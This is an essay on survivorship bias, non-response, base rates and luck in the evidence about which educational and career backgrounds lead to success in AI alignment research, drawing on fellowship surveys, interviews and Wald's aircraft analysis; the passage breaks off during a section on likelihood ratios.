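# Survivorship bias and other limits of the evidence on which backgrounds succeed in alignment research

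## The question and the evidence available

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their makers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. The field is young and has no standard qualification. People have entered it from computer science and mathematics, but also from a neuroscience doctorate or a data science job, and those who want to follow them ask which backgrounds lead to success. Background here means a person's degrees, discipline, earlier jobs, publications and route into the field. Most available answers rely on interviews with people who got in, surveys of fellowship alumni and the careers of a few famous researchers. The best-known weakness of such evidence is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the people who made it through a process and not those it removed. Other weaknesses include small samples, disagreement over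 what counts as success, and not knowing what the same people would have done otherwise.

An applicant deciding whether to begin a doctorate has several years of work at stake, and selectors face the same question about many applicants at once. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants, according to a working analysis of its selection (2026). In late 2025 MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. Organisations with this shortage hire few people, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials or even publications.

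Funders of a programme also back its assumptions about who will succeed. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS sought people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Its funders are therefore betting that an unusual background is not a great handicap. They may well be right, but this is an empirical claim, and it matters what kind of empirical claim it is.

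### Describing, predicting and explaining

Advice about careers in alignment often conflates three kinds of claim. A descriptive claim is about the make-up of the field, such as the share of current researchers who hold a PhD. A predictive claim is about people who try to enter the field, such as how likely those with a PhD are to succeed. A causal claim is about the effect of the degree itself, such as whether a given person would be more likely to succeed with a PhD than without one.

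Suppose that 100 people work as alignment researchers and 20 of them hold a PhD. That description is complete and correct in both of the invented cases below.

| | PhD holders who tried | PhD holders who succeeded | Others who tried | Others who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 20 (40%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Case B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

In case A, a PhD holder who tries is twice as likely to succeed as anyone else, and in case B, half as likely. A survey of working researchers would find in both cases that 20 in 100 have PhDs, because the cases differ only in how many people tried. That number is the denominator of the success rate, and further study of the 100 successes cannot recover it.

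If case A is true, a selector with nothing else to go on could reasonably favour applicants with a PhD, but a student could not conclude from the same figures that a PhD would help. The same figures could arise if only early research experience mattered. For example, people who did research as undergraduates might succeed 60% of the time and people who did not 10% of the time, with or without a PhD. Those with that experience might also be more likely to get a PhD, so that 30 of the 50 PhD holders have it, compared with 80 of the 400 others. The PhD holders would then produce 18 successes from the experienced group and 2 from the rest, for a total of 20, while the others would produce 48 and 32, for a total of 80. These are exactly the figures of case A, even though the PhD has not improved anybody's chances. Early research experience is a confounder here, a factor that influences both a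 person's background and their success.

So the selector and the student need different evidence. A degree that doesn't contribute to success can still help a selector sort applications if it predicts success, though in this example the selector would do better to ask about early research directly. A student choosing how to spend the next five years needs to know whether the degree itself would improve their chances.

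### Interviews, a survey and a set of profiles

The most detailed accounts of individual careers come from Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, which interviewed eleven AI safety researchers about their skills and paths into the field. All eleven had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at college, most commonly computer science or mathematics. Most had done research as undergraduates, often on something other than AI safety. Three had dropped out of a PhD programme, and almost all the others had finished a PhD or were still working on one. All were at least somewhat familiar with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or with the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning.

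The write-up says that the eleven are not a random sample and that readers should bear survivorship bias in mind. The statement that "almost everyone has a PhD or is doing one" also doesn't show what people had before they entered the field, because several of the eleven entered it before starting a PhD. Ondrej Bajgar first spent two years in a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks from advanced technology. William Saunders did a summer fellowship and an internship in AI safety, then started a PhD, which he left before writing a thesis. Stephen Casper did an internship in the field before he went to MIT for his doctorate. These doctorates, finished or not, are therefore not evidence about which backgrounds get people into the field.

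The interviews do establish that certain routes exist. John Wentworth, for example, worked for five years as a data scientist, quit a startup job in 2018 and had a grant for alignment research by that autumn. But eleven interviews with people in the field provide no evidence of how many other data scientists quit and got no grant.

Surveys of alumni come closer to a count, because a fellowship at least has a record of everyone it admitted. MATS published the best-known one in September 2024. It is now dated, since it covers the first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and most of the answers date from early to mid 2024. The 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of those programmes, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and that some 85 did not answer. If those 85 fared differently from the respondents, the results are off by an unknown amount. The highest degree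 was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, the related study of how to limit the harm that a misaligned system could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Just over half (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Some 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. When asked, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. MATS had no comparison group to check that opinion against.

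Even the survey's degree figures may not show what degrees MATS fellows hold on arrival. Among respondents, 20% had a PhD, but in the cohort directly after these four, in winter 2023–24, MATS counted only 10% of scholars with a PhD and 17% with a master's as their highest degree, while 48% were still studying for a degree. The intake may have changed, alumni with higher degrees may have been more willing to answer the survey, or some respondents may have finished a degree between the fellowship and the survey. The published percentages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

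The largest of the three sources is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, for which he went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships by hand. MATS had the most profiles, 218, followed by the governance fellowship GovAI with 118. Clay found only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimated that these were between a third and a half of the total. The post appears to date from around the turn of 2025–26, since a comment beneath it cites a total of 446 MATS alumni, the figure MATS used in its call for summer 2026.

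Clay's firmest results concern movement between fellowships. Of the people in the dataset, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, 12.4% before the one in question and 11.1% after it. Readers are more likely to remember that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, a figure Clay called directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted as working in the field. The figure also isn't specific to alignment research, because Clay groups four of the nine fellowships (GovAI, ERA, IAPS and Talos), with about two fifths of the profiles, under governance.

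### Outcomes by background

None of these three sources breaks down outcomes by background. Nonlinear's interviewees had all succeeded to some degree, so there was no variation in outcome to report. Clay listed the link between academic background and later path as an open question that others might study with his data. MATS recorded both degrees and outcomes in 2024, but reported outcomes only for all respondents combined.

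The published totals from the MATS survey don't show whether a PhD helps or makes no difference. About 14 of the 72 respondents held a PhD, and about 56 of the 72 were doing alignment work. If all 14 PhD holders were among those 56, their success rate would be 100%, against 72% for everyone else (42 of 58). If all 14 were instead among the 16 who were not doing alignment work, their rate would be zero, against 97% for everyone else (56 of 58). Neither extreme is at all likely, but the totals are compatible with both and with everything in between.

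MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis in 2026, but it seems not to have been published as of early October. The call for summer 2026 gives a headline figure of about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security, without breaking it down by background. The working analysis of May 2026 is much more detailed, drawing on application records, mentors' ratings, publications and a newer alumni survey. However, it deserves less weight than a finished report because it is unsigned and hosted outside MATS's own website.

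The newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS's analysis breaks down the outcomes of 106 of them by cohort, but again not by degree or discipline. Two other parts of it do include education, as one of several items from the application form. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares those items with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows in three cohorts, of 57, 67 and 55 people. Together, the items accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and no single item was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. The accompanying summary puts the share at under 25%, but two of these three figures are higher. This is the right kind of predictive evidence, and it does not support the idea that formal education strongly predicts mentors' ratings. However, it covers only people whom MATS had already admitted, and the text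 reports no average rating for PhD holders or any other degree group.

The other part, MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, applies much the same method to whether a fellow went on to publish. The models ranked a fellow who published above one who did not between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, since the analysis tested the models on the same small groups it had fitted them to. In the two latest cohorts, a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications contributed most to the predictions. Publication rates by degree are again missing.

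MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* provides a record of who applied, which neither the interviews nor the alumni surveys could offer. The share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, then fell to 8% in the tenth. The fall may be overstated, because the percentages for the tenth cohort add up to only 75, while those for earlier cohorts add up to roughly 100. A quarter of the tenth cohort's applicants therefore have no recorded level of education, and the true doctoral share could be a good deal higher. These figures still provide a rough denominator. Combined with data on the later careers of applicants with and without a doctorate, they could be used to estimate how PhD holders who apply fare, not just to describe MATS's intake.

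In September 2026, MATS advertised for an analyst, to start by 1 December, who would build a reliable record of fellows' careers and research and find out, among other things, which factors predict the best outcomes. In the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be".

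## Survivorship bias: when those who failed or left are missing

A reliable record of fellows' careers would have to include the fellows who gave up alignment research, and they are the hardest to find. Survivorship bias means treating the success rate among the people who remain as if it were the rate among everyone who started. People might leave alignment research because they are rejected in a hiring round, their grant runs out, or they are offered a better-paid job elsewhere.

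Missing people bias a success rate only when leaving depends on the outcome under study, either directly or through something that affects both. Suppose that 200 people start out, 80 of them are capable of strong work, and 100 leave. If they leave for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a family move, about 40 of the 80 and 60 of the other 120 will remain, so the rate is still 40%. But if 90 of the 100 who leave come from the weaker group, 70 of the 100 who remain are capable of strong work, and a survey of them finds a rate of 70%.

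### Wald's damaged aircraft

The usual illustration comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers planned to armour the fuselages of their bombers because the planes that returned had many bullet holes there and few around the engines. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to protect the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come back.

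The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for the scene. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman traced the story to Wald's own technical memoranda, which contain no recommendation to the military, and to two vague passages in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Casselman's postscript adds a later note in which Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out methods to estimate which parts were vulnerable. The note is some evidence for the officers' mistake, but not for the dramatic exchange. The designer of the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots explains in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes* that he drew the original around 2005 for his conference talks, with fictitious dots on the outline of what was probably a cargo plane.

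Wald's actual work is more useful for studying careers than the legend about it. In 1943 he wrote eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. He started with the number of planes that took part in combat and the number of hits on each plane that returned. In one example, 400 planes go out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Wald assumed that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that each hit was equally dangerous, however many had come before it.

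Let q be the probability that a plane survives a hit. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then the survivors of 32/q planes, the 20 with two hits are the survivors of 20/q² planes, and so on. All these groups together must add up to 80, which is the 400 planes that went out minus the 320 that returned untouched:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so Wald could calculate, without examining any lost planes, that about 15% of hits brought a plane down.

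To compare parts of the plane, he also needed to know how likely a hit was to land on each part, so he used the part's share of the exposed area. In a second example, also hypothetical, 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the area but have only 19% of the hits. Dividing their share of hits by their share of area and multiplying by 0.85, the overall probability of surviving a hit, gives a 61% probability of surviving an engine hit, so 39% of engine hits are fatal. The fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits, and the same calculation makes only 5% of fuselage hits fatal. He mentions armour near the end of the last memorandum, as one possible use of such results.

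Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew how many there were and made a reasonable assumption about where the enemy had hit them. A similar correction for careers would require the number of people who set out to do alignment research and the share of them with each background, but Nonlinear's interviews provide neither.

### Why risky routes look best

Survivorship bias can do more than make everyone's chances look too good. It can also reverse the order of two routes, as in this invented example:

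| | Started | Stayed | Did strong work | Success among those who stayed | Success among those who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 200 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 7.5% |
| Route B | 200 | 120 | 48 | 40% | 24% |

In this example, everyone who left counts as not having done strong work in the field. Someone who interviewed only the people who stayed would recommend route A, but a newcomer who followed that advice would be less than a third as likely to succeed as one who took route B.

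The order reverses because people who do not succeed are more likely to leave the field on route A than on route B. Only 5 of the 185 people without strong work on route A stay, compared with 72 of 152 on route B. If half of these people had stayed on each route, the success rates among those who stayed would be about 14% for A and 39% for B. Both figures would still be too high, but B would correctly rank above A.

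Survivorship bias exaggerates the success of risky routes most, because they produce extreme results and the worst of these disappear. Imagine that people stay in the field only if their work scores at least 50 out of 100. On a cautious route, half the people score 45 and half score 55, for an average of 50. On a risky route, 20% score 90 and 80% score 10, for an average of 26. Among those who stay, the averages are 55 and 90. If the risky route became much worse, so that 95% of people on it scored 10, its true average would fall to 14, but the average among those who stay would still be 90. A smaller share of people would stay, but nobody would notice this without knowing how many had started.

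Research on business has the same problem. Krakovsky (2004) describes how Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, heard a seminar speaker praise serial entrepreneurs for their persistence and for winning support for projects most people doubted. Denrell thought an entrepreneur would need the same traits to fail spectacularly. In finance, Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that when poorly performing funds drop out of the data, differences in volatility can make past returns appear to predict future ones. In their numerical examples, the effect was large enough to explain the evidence other researchers had given for such predictability.

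The riskiest route into alignment research is probably to leave a job or degree and do independent research on short grants. John Wentworth's move from data science is on record because it worked. Someone who made the same move but got no grant would probably have returned to data science, and interviewers would have had no reason to contact them. By contrast, a doctoral student whose alignment project fails may well stay enrolled and still appear in a survey of the field. Interviews with established researchers are therefore likely to overstate the success of the independent route relative to the doctorate. They do not show that the independent route is the worse choice, because the number of people who started each route is unknown.

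### Who leaves alignment research

People who stay in the field publish papers, write forum posts and appear on staff pages. Someone who tries for a year and then returns to software engineering may leave no record except rejected applications, which employers and funders keep private. Even a search meant to include everyone can miss such people. For example, Clay found fellowship alumni through LinkedIn, where those who now work in an unrelated field have less reason to mention the fellowship. His rough estimate that 80% are still in AI safety may therefore be too high.

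If MATS's similar figure applies to all 446 of its fellows, about 90 are doing something other than AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 lists several organisations that alumni have founded, but does not describe these people or the backgrounds they started with.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports early career outcomes for 36 scholars in a follow-on phase of the fellowship. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. As of December 2024, 17% had not found employment. A third were pursuing independent research, while only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. The group had done well by one common standard, since 75% had published results in some form. But five months is too short to learn who will leave the field, especially among people without a permanent job.

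Nobody seems to have published how many of the independent researchers in the 2024 alumni survey were still doing such work one or two years later, so the rate at which they leave is unknown. Some respondents' remarks suggest why a person might leave. One had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent research as gruelling and lonely, and a third had a postdoctoral post on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

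None of these remarks is about a lack of ability. If people leave because of money or stress, regardless of how good their work is, the work of those who stay is a fair guide to the quality of everyone's work. But judging a newcomer's chances of lasting from those who stayed would still be a mistake. Money also varies with background. A former software engineer with savings can get through a gap between grants that would force a recent graduate out. In a survey of those who remain, the engineer's experience could then look like the cause of success when the savings made the difference.

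People can also leave alignment research without failing. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the report on the 2024 survey, lists three alumni who classed their work as AI capabilities, or work that makes AI systems more powerful. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at a startup incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) Whether such people count as having left depends on the outcome measure, and researchers have to decide this before they can calculate an attrition rate.

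### Advice from those who left

Career advice in science generally comes from people who are still scientists. Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy (2021), in *Beware survivorship bias in advice on science careers*, argue that this is a major flaw. They use their own careers as evidence. Two were postdoctoral researchers in ecology and the third was a lecturer in learning and teaching. Rabaiotti and her friends heard of job opportunities over drinks with senior scientists, and an unplanned Twitter hashtag led to her first book. Kennedy had to leave English literature, her original field, because she could not afford to stay in insecure and badly paid teaching posts.

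Their strongest point is that the bias sustains itself. Senior researchers had repeatedly assumed that the three could go without pay for long periods. People who can afford this are more likely to stay, rise to a position where others ask them for advice, and recommend what they did. Nobody hears the advice of those who left because they couldn't afford it. Hemprich-Bennett and colleagues also warn that researchers who study current scientists may conclude that early setbacks are good for a career, because their studies leave out the people whom the same setbacks drove away.

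The 2024 MATS survey suggests why this matters in alignment. In it, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Advice from these alumni about working unpaid for a few months would be honest but of little use to many of the other 70%.

A longer version of the article says in its subtitle that people who want fair careers advice should talk to those who left as well as those who stayed. This would be an easy improvement for alignment. For instance, most of Nonlinear's eleven interviewees had done research as undergraduates. If most people who left had done so too, undergraduate research would seem a much weaker explanation of who succeeds. People who left can also describe hardships that successful researchers never faced, such as a year without income, and whether they left because of the work itself or the conditions around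 it.

But interviews with eleven people who left would not provide a success rate any more than interviews with eleven who stayed. Those who still have friends in the field would also be easier to contact, while those who left angry or embarrassed might not reply. Their explanations need as much caution as those of successful people, since a person may prefer to blame a funder for a project that was going badly, or blame themselves for what was mostly bad luck. Interpreting these accounts raises a related problem. Krakovsky reports Denrell's view that even people with equal information about a success and a failure describe the same behaviour as visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. An interviewer could reduce this risk by asking both groups the same factual questions and having someone who does not know the outcomes classify the answers.

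### Non-response and worst-case bounds

The 2024 MATS survey has a related weakness, the risk of non-response bias. Its organisers had a list that included people who later left the field, but more than half of those on it did not answer. The results are biased if those who answered differ from those who did not. Survivorship bias arises earlier, when people drop out of the group before anyone studies it. The two can occur together, because alumni who have left the field may be less interested in a survey about it.

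Non-response can make a programme look worse as well as better, because busy researchers with good jobs may also ignore a questionnaire. MATS, however, warns of a strong bias towards engaged alumni in its 2025 survey. In the table of results, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort are linked to an AI safety organisation. That would be a remarkably high retention rate, but the written summary gives a lower range, from 50% to over 80%. The table also places every respondent from the latest cohort at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and 94% of them at a safety organisation. These two columns can hardly both record people's current jobs.

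When the full list of alumni is known, the largest possible error from non-response can be calculated. In the 2024 survey, 46% of the 157 alumni responded, and 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, so respondents doing alignment work make up about 36% of all alumni (0.46 × 0.78). If none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the true share would be 36%, or about 56 people. If all of them were, it would be 90% (36% plus the 54% who didn't respond), or about 141 people.

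These are worst-case bounds, and they require no assumption about why people did not answer. The gap between them always equals the share who did not answer, here 54 percentage points, so a larger programme with the same response rate would have equally wide bounds. Neither extreme is plausible, but the bounds are still useful for working out what must be true of the non-respondents for a claim to hold. For most alumni to be doing alignment work, for example, about 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27%) would have to be doing it. That seems a modest requirement, and the claim that a majority stayed is much safer than the claim that 78% did.

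Missing responses create even more uncertainty in comparisons between backgrounds. Suppose that 46% of alumni with a PhD and 46% of those without one answered a survey, and that 78% of the respondents in each group were doing alignment work. The true share in each group could then be anywhere from 36% to 90%. PhD holders might be ahead or behind by as much as 54 points, even though the survey showed no difference.

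Public career records are the most direct way to narrow the bounds. In a comment on the 2024 report, its authors said they were looking up where each alumnus had ended up, since this information is usually public. Suppose such a search found out what 60 of the 85 non-respondents were doing, and 30 of them were in alignment. The true share would then lie between 55% and 71%. The estimate should still account for the remaining 25, because safety researchers usually have a public page that mentions their work, so people the search cannot find are more likely to have left.

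Another option is to check how respondents differ from non-respondents. In a discussion of the *2022 AI expert survey results*, a researcher who had worked on an earlier survey of AI experts suggested collecting demographic data on people who did not answer, then testing whether the traits that affect response are also associated with particular answers. MATS could do this because it has an application form for every fellow. If alumni with a PhD answered more often, MATS could give their answers less weight. This would correct only for differences recorded on the form, which would not include a fellow's later disappointment with the field.

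Extrapolation replaces the missing answers with an assumption. If non-respondents do alignment work at the same rate as respondents, the overall share is 78%, and if they do so at half that rate, it is 57%. Because the result depends on the assumption, a programme that extrapolates should publish results for more than one. Wald's estimates of aircraft survival also depended on what he assumed. He obtained a single probability of survival by assuming that every hit was equally dangerous, but could calculate only limits when he assumed that later hits were at least as dangerous as earlier ones.

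## Famous researchers and missing base rates

Newcomers often reason from the careers of well-known researchers, which are easier to remember than a table of percentages. One such career proves that a route into alignment research is possible, but it reveals almost nothing about the base rate, which is how common success is among everyone who tried the route. Even a survey with half its answers missing starts from a known number of people, whereas a single career comes with no count of the others who tried the same route.

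### What a single case can prove

In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), Lawrence Chan describes his unpromising start. In early 2023 he was a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and he had previously been a doctoral student at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes that he deliberately avoided scientific and technical subjects in high school and could not program when he started university. At a workshop in 2015, the organiser told him that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected him for an internship in 2017 and 2018, both times without an interview.

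Beth Barnes, who was running ARC's evaluations project at the time, added her own history to Chan's post. She felt she was barely scraping by in her computer science courses. She then spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced at the start, and concluded technical research was not for her. None of the big technology companies she applied to gave her an interview. An AI lab chose not to extend her fixed-term job and instead offered her a very junior role as an operations assistant.

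Other researchers have come from unexpected disciplines. In *Career Advice*, Keeling describes going from a philosophy doctorate on the ethics of self-driving cars to a job as a research scientist at Google. He works in responsible AI, a neighbouring field, but as with John Wentworth's move from data science, few people would have recommended his route in advance.

Each of these cases shows that a particular path into the field is possible. Chan's career, for example, shows that someone who starts university unable to program can become a safety researcher. Survivorship bias doesn't weaken this argument, because one success is enough to prove it, however many failures went unrecorded.

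However, the proof covers only what the person actually lacked. Chan started without much mathematics but later studied for a doctorate at Berkeley, so his case does not show that a researcher can do without mathematical training. He also applied for his first internships when the field was much smaller, and a route that was open in 2017 may since have closed or become easier.

Even so, a single example of success can help people who have become too discouraged. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and REMIX, another research programme, and to many more who were too scared to apply for any technical research job after one bad conversation with a senior researcher. It may help them to know that CHAI rejected Scott Emmons for an internship and that he later became a doctoral student there.

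Chan also makes the stronger claim that most people take negative evaluations too seriously. Whether that is true depends on how often rejected people would have done well, which neither his career nor Barnes's can establish. He presents the claim as a guess, in a post he says took about four hours, and warns that some readers need the opposite advice.

### Reversing a conditional probability

If alignment research had ten famous figures and four of them had no PhD, the probability that a famous researcher has no PhD would be 40%. A newcomer without a PhD needs a different conditional probability, that of someone without a PhD becoming famous, which can be very small even when the first is large.

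The table shows two invented pools of 1,000 entrants that could each have produced the same ten people.

| | Entrants without a PhD | Of these, famous | Entrants with a PhD | Of these, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| Second pool | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 6 (0.75%) |

In the first pool, entrants with a PhD are six times as likely to become famous as those without one, but in the second they are less than half as likely. The ten successes alone cannot show which pool is the real one.

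Bayes' rule, the formula that connects the two probabilities, shows exactly what is missing:

P(famous given no PhD) = P(no PhD given famous) × P(famous) / P(no PhD)

In the first pool, the chance of becoming famous without a PhD is 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.8, or 0.5%. The overall 1% probability of becoming famous is also a factor in the calculation for PhD holders, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared. As Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) show in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, the comparison then depends on only two shares. People without a PhD have the better chance if they make up a larger share of the famous than of the entrants. Here, both groups have a 1% chance when 400 of the 1,000 entrants have no PhD.

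To find out whether people with or without PhDs do better, a reader needs only the share of entrants who had no PhD, not a complete record of failures or an estimate of how rare fame is. Nobody knows that share for alignment research. MATS's record of its applicants comes closest, but these people applied to one fellowship, and most did so years after today's famous researchers entered the field.

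Even with better records, someone would have to decide whom to count. Lifchits and colleagues cite an article on American students in which 57% had not finished college after six years but only 33% had dropped out entirely. At Harvard, 2% dropped out. Each figure would be a defensible base rate for college dropouts, and each would lead to a different conclusion. The same difficulty arises with Chan, who went on leave from his doctorate in 2022 to work at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and by early 2023 called himself a former doctoral student. A count of famous researchers without a PhD might include him, although he had spent years working towards one.

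The comparison also works only if the ten people are typical of famous researchers, but people who collect unusual careers don't choose typical ones. Lifchits and colleagues show the effect with a diagram in which four of five hand-picked successes share a feature. Only six of all 17 successes have it, and in the whole population it is more closely associated with failure. A writer looking for successful researchers without a PhD could produce a similar list in which every statement was true.

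A milder form of this selection occurs within each person's story. Chan and Barnes listed their setbacks because they were writing about discouraging evaluations. But Berkeley had accepted Chan for a doctorate, and an AI lab had hired Barnes for the job it later declined to extend. A reader with the same rejections but neither success is in a different position.

### How one-sided examples affect readers

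Readers might discount such stories, especially when the writer warns them. Lifchits and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to bet on one of two unnamed company founders, a college graduate or a college dropout, and won a dollar if their choice had started a "unicorn", a start-up valued at more than a billion dollars.

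Before betting, one group saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had graduated. A second group saw the same five companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. This was possible because many unicorns have both kinds of founder. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek dropped out. A third group saw no examples.

In both groups with examples, the experimenters told participants that plenty of unicorns had the opposite kind of founder, then asked questions to check that they understood how one-sided the examples were. They also explained that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis excluded anyone who failed these checks, which left 1,317 people.

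Among participants who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had seen no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. People therefore relied on the examples even though they knew the examples were one-sided, and the choice of examples changed the share betting on the graduate by 55 percentage points. Most participants were also at least fairly confident in their bet (85% of those who had seen graduates and 78% of those who had seen dropouts).

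Many participants also explained their bet with a cause, such as the persistence of graduates or the creativity of dropouts, though the experimenters had given no reason why either kind of founder should do better. This was true of 49% of the people who saw graduates, 32% of those who saw dropouts and 66% of those who saw no examples, so people did not need examples to come up with causes. But the examples did affect which side the explanations favoured. Of the explanations from people who had seen graduates, 85% favoured the graduate, compared with 38% from people who had seen dropouts.

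The 55-point difference may not apply directly to career decisions. The stakes were tiny, since each bet had a 1 in 500 chance of winning a dollar. Participants also had to choose one of the two founders, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Someone deciding whether to leave a doctorate has more time to think and more to lose. On the other hand, Lifchits and colleagues point out that their examples were bare lists of names, without the storytelling that makes a real success story persuasive.

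The result matters because the more careful writers of career advice rely on warnings. Keeling, for instance, tells readers that survivorship bias will taint his advice and that he cannot reliably separate his own qualities from being in the right place at the right time. The experiment could not measure how much warnings help, because everyone who saw examples also received a warning. It does show that examples can still have a large effect on people who have read and understood a warning.

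### Complete records and the age of founders

In business, too, the most successful founders are older on average than many people think. The impression that they are young may come from famous examples such as Mark Zuckerberg. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used American administrative data on firms, workers and owners to study start-ups systematically. Among the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new ventures, the founders' mean age when they started the company was 45.0. The findings were similar for high-technology sectors, entrepreneurial hubs and companies whose founders had made a successful exit.

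A mean age of 45 disproves the idea that successful founders are mostly very young, but it does not by itself show that older founders have better odds. Because administrative records also include the ventures that did not grow, Azoulay and colleagues could report that founders with earlier experience in the same industry had much higher rates of success. That experience predicts success, but the result does not establish that it causes it.

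The findings about founders may not apply to alignment research, which may reward quite different things than starting a company does. But they do show that a popular impression can be badly wrong even when every example behind it is true.

Fame can also distort the evidence. When Lifchits and colleagues looked for companies founded by a graduate and a dropout, they had trouble finding pairs who were equally prominent, and the dropout tended to be better known. For example, far more people have heard of Mark Zuckerberg, who dropped out, than of his Facebook co-founder Eduardo Saverin. If unusual careers also attract more attention in alignment, people without standard qualifications will be more common among the field's famous researchers than among equally good researchers.

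### Extreme success and luck

Even complete records would not make the most famous people the best ones to imitate, because they may also have been the luckiest. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) start from earlier findings that noise and self-reinforcing early advantages weaken the link between performance and ability. They conclude that under these conditions the top performers can be less able than people who did somewhat less well. They argue that exceptional performance often occurs in exceptional circumstances, so it is stronger evidence of the circumstances than of skill.

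An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of 1,000 researchers are highly skilled. Of the 800 who work on steady projects, where skill decides the result, the 400 skilled people score 80 out of 100 and the 400 less skilled people score 40. The other 200, half of them skilled, work on long shots that depend entirely on chance, and 20 of them score 100 while 180 score 10. Everyone who scores 80 is skilled, but only about half of those who score 100 are. This is not survivorship bias, because the data include everyone. A newcomer learning good research habits should still study the 400 people who score 80 before the 20 who score 100.

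Keeling's early work on self-driving cars helped him get a research post at Stanford, where he found that people took him much more seriously. He doubts that he would have got into Google without applying from Stanford or a similar university. He now considers the ethics of self-driving cars, as a field, largely a waste of time, though by his account it led to a position where he could work on better topics. Someone who saw only the job at Google might wrongly credit his judgement in choosing that first topic.

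Researchers can also become famous for backing an idea before others took it seriously. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Someone who regularly makes extreme predictions will sometimes be right about an event that more careful forecasters missed, but will usually be wrong. To judge such a researcher, a newcomer would have to look at all of their earlier bets, not just the one that made them famous.

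These arguments rely on models, and how well they apply to a field depends on how much of its success comes from chance. Some related evidence comes from a study of earnings, discussed in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, which found that cognitive ability levels off among the best paid. Nobody seems to have measured how much chance contributes to success in alignment research, and it would be unfair to conclude that its best-known researchers were merely lucky.

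### How far one story should move a reader

A reader can use the likelihood ratio to decide how much weight a story deserves. It is the probability of hearing the story if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if a rival hypothesis is true. The reader's new odds on the first hypothesis should equal their old odds multiplied by this ratio.

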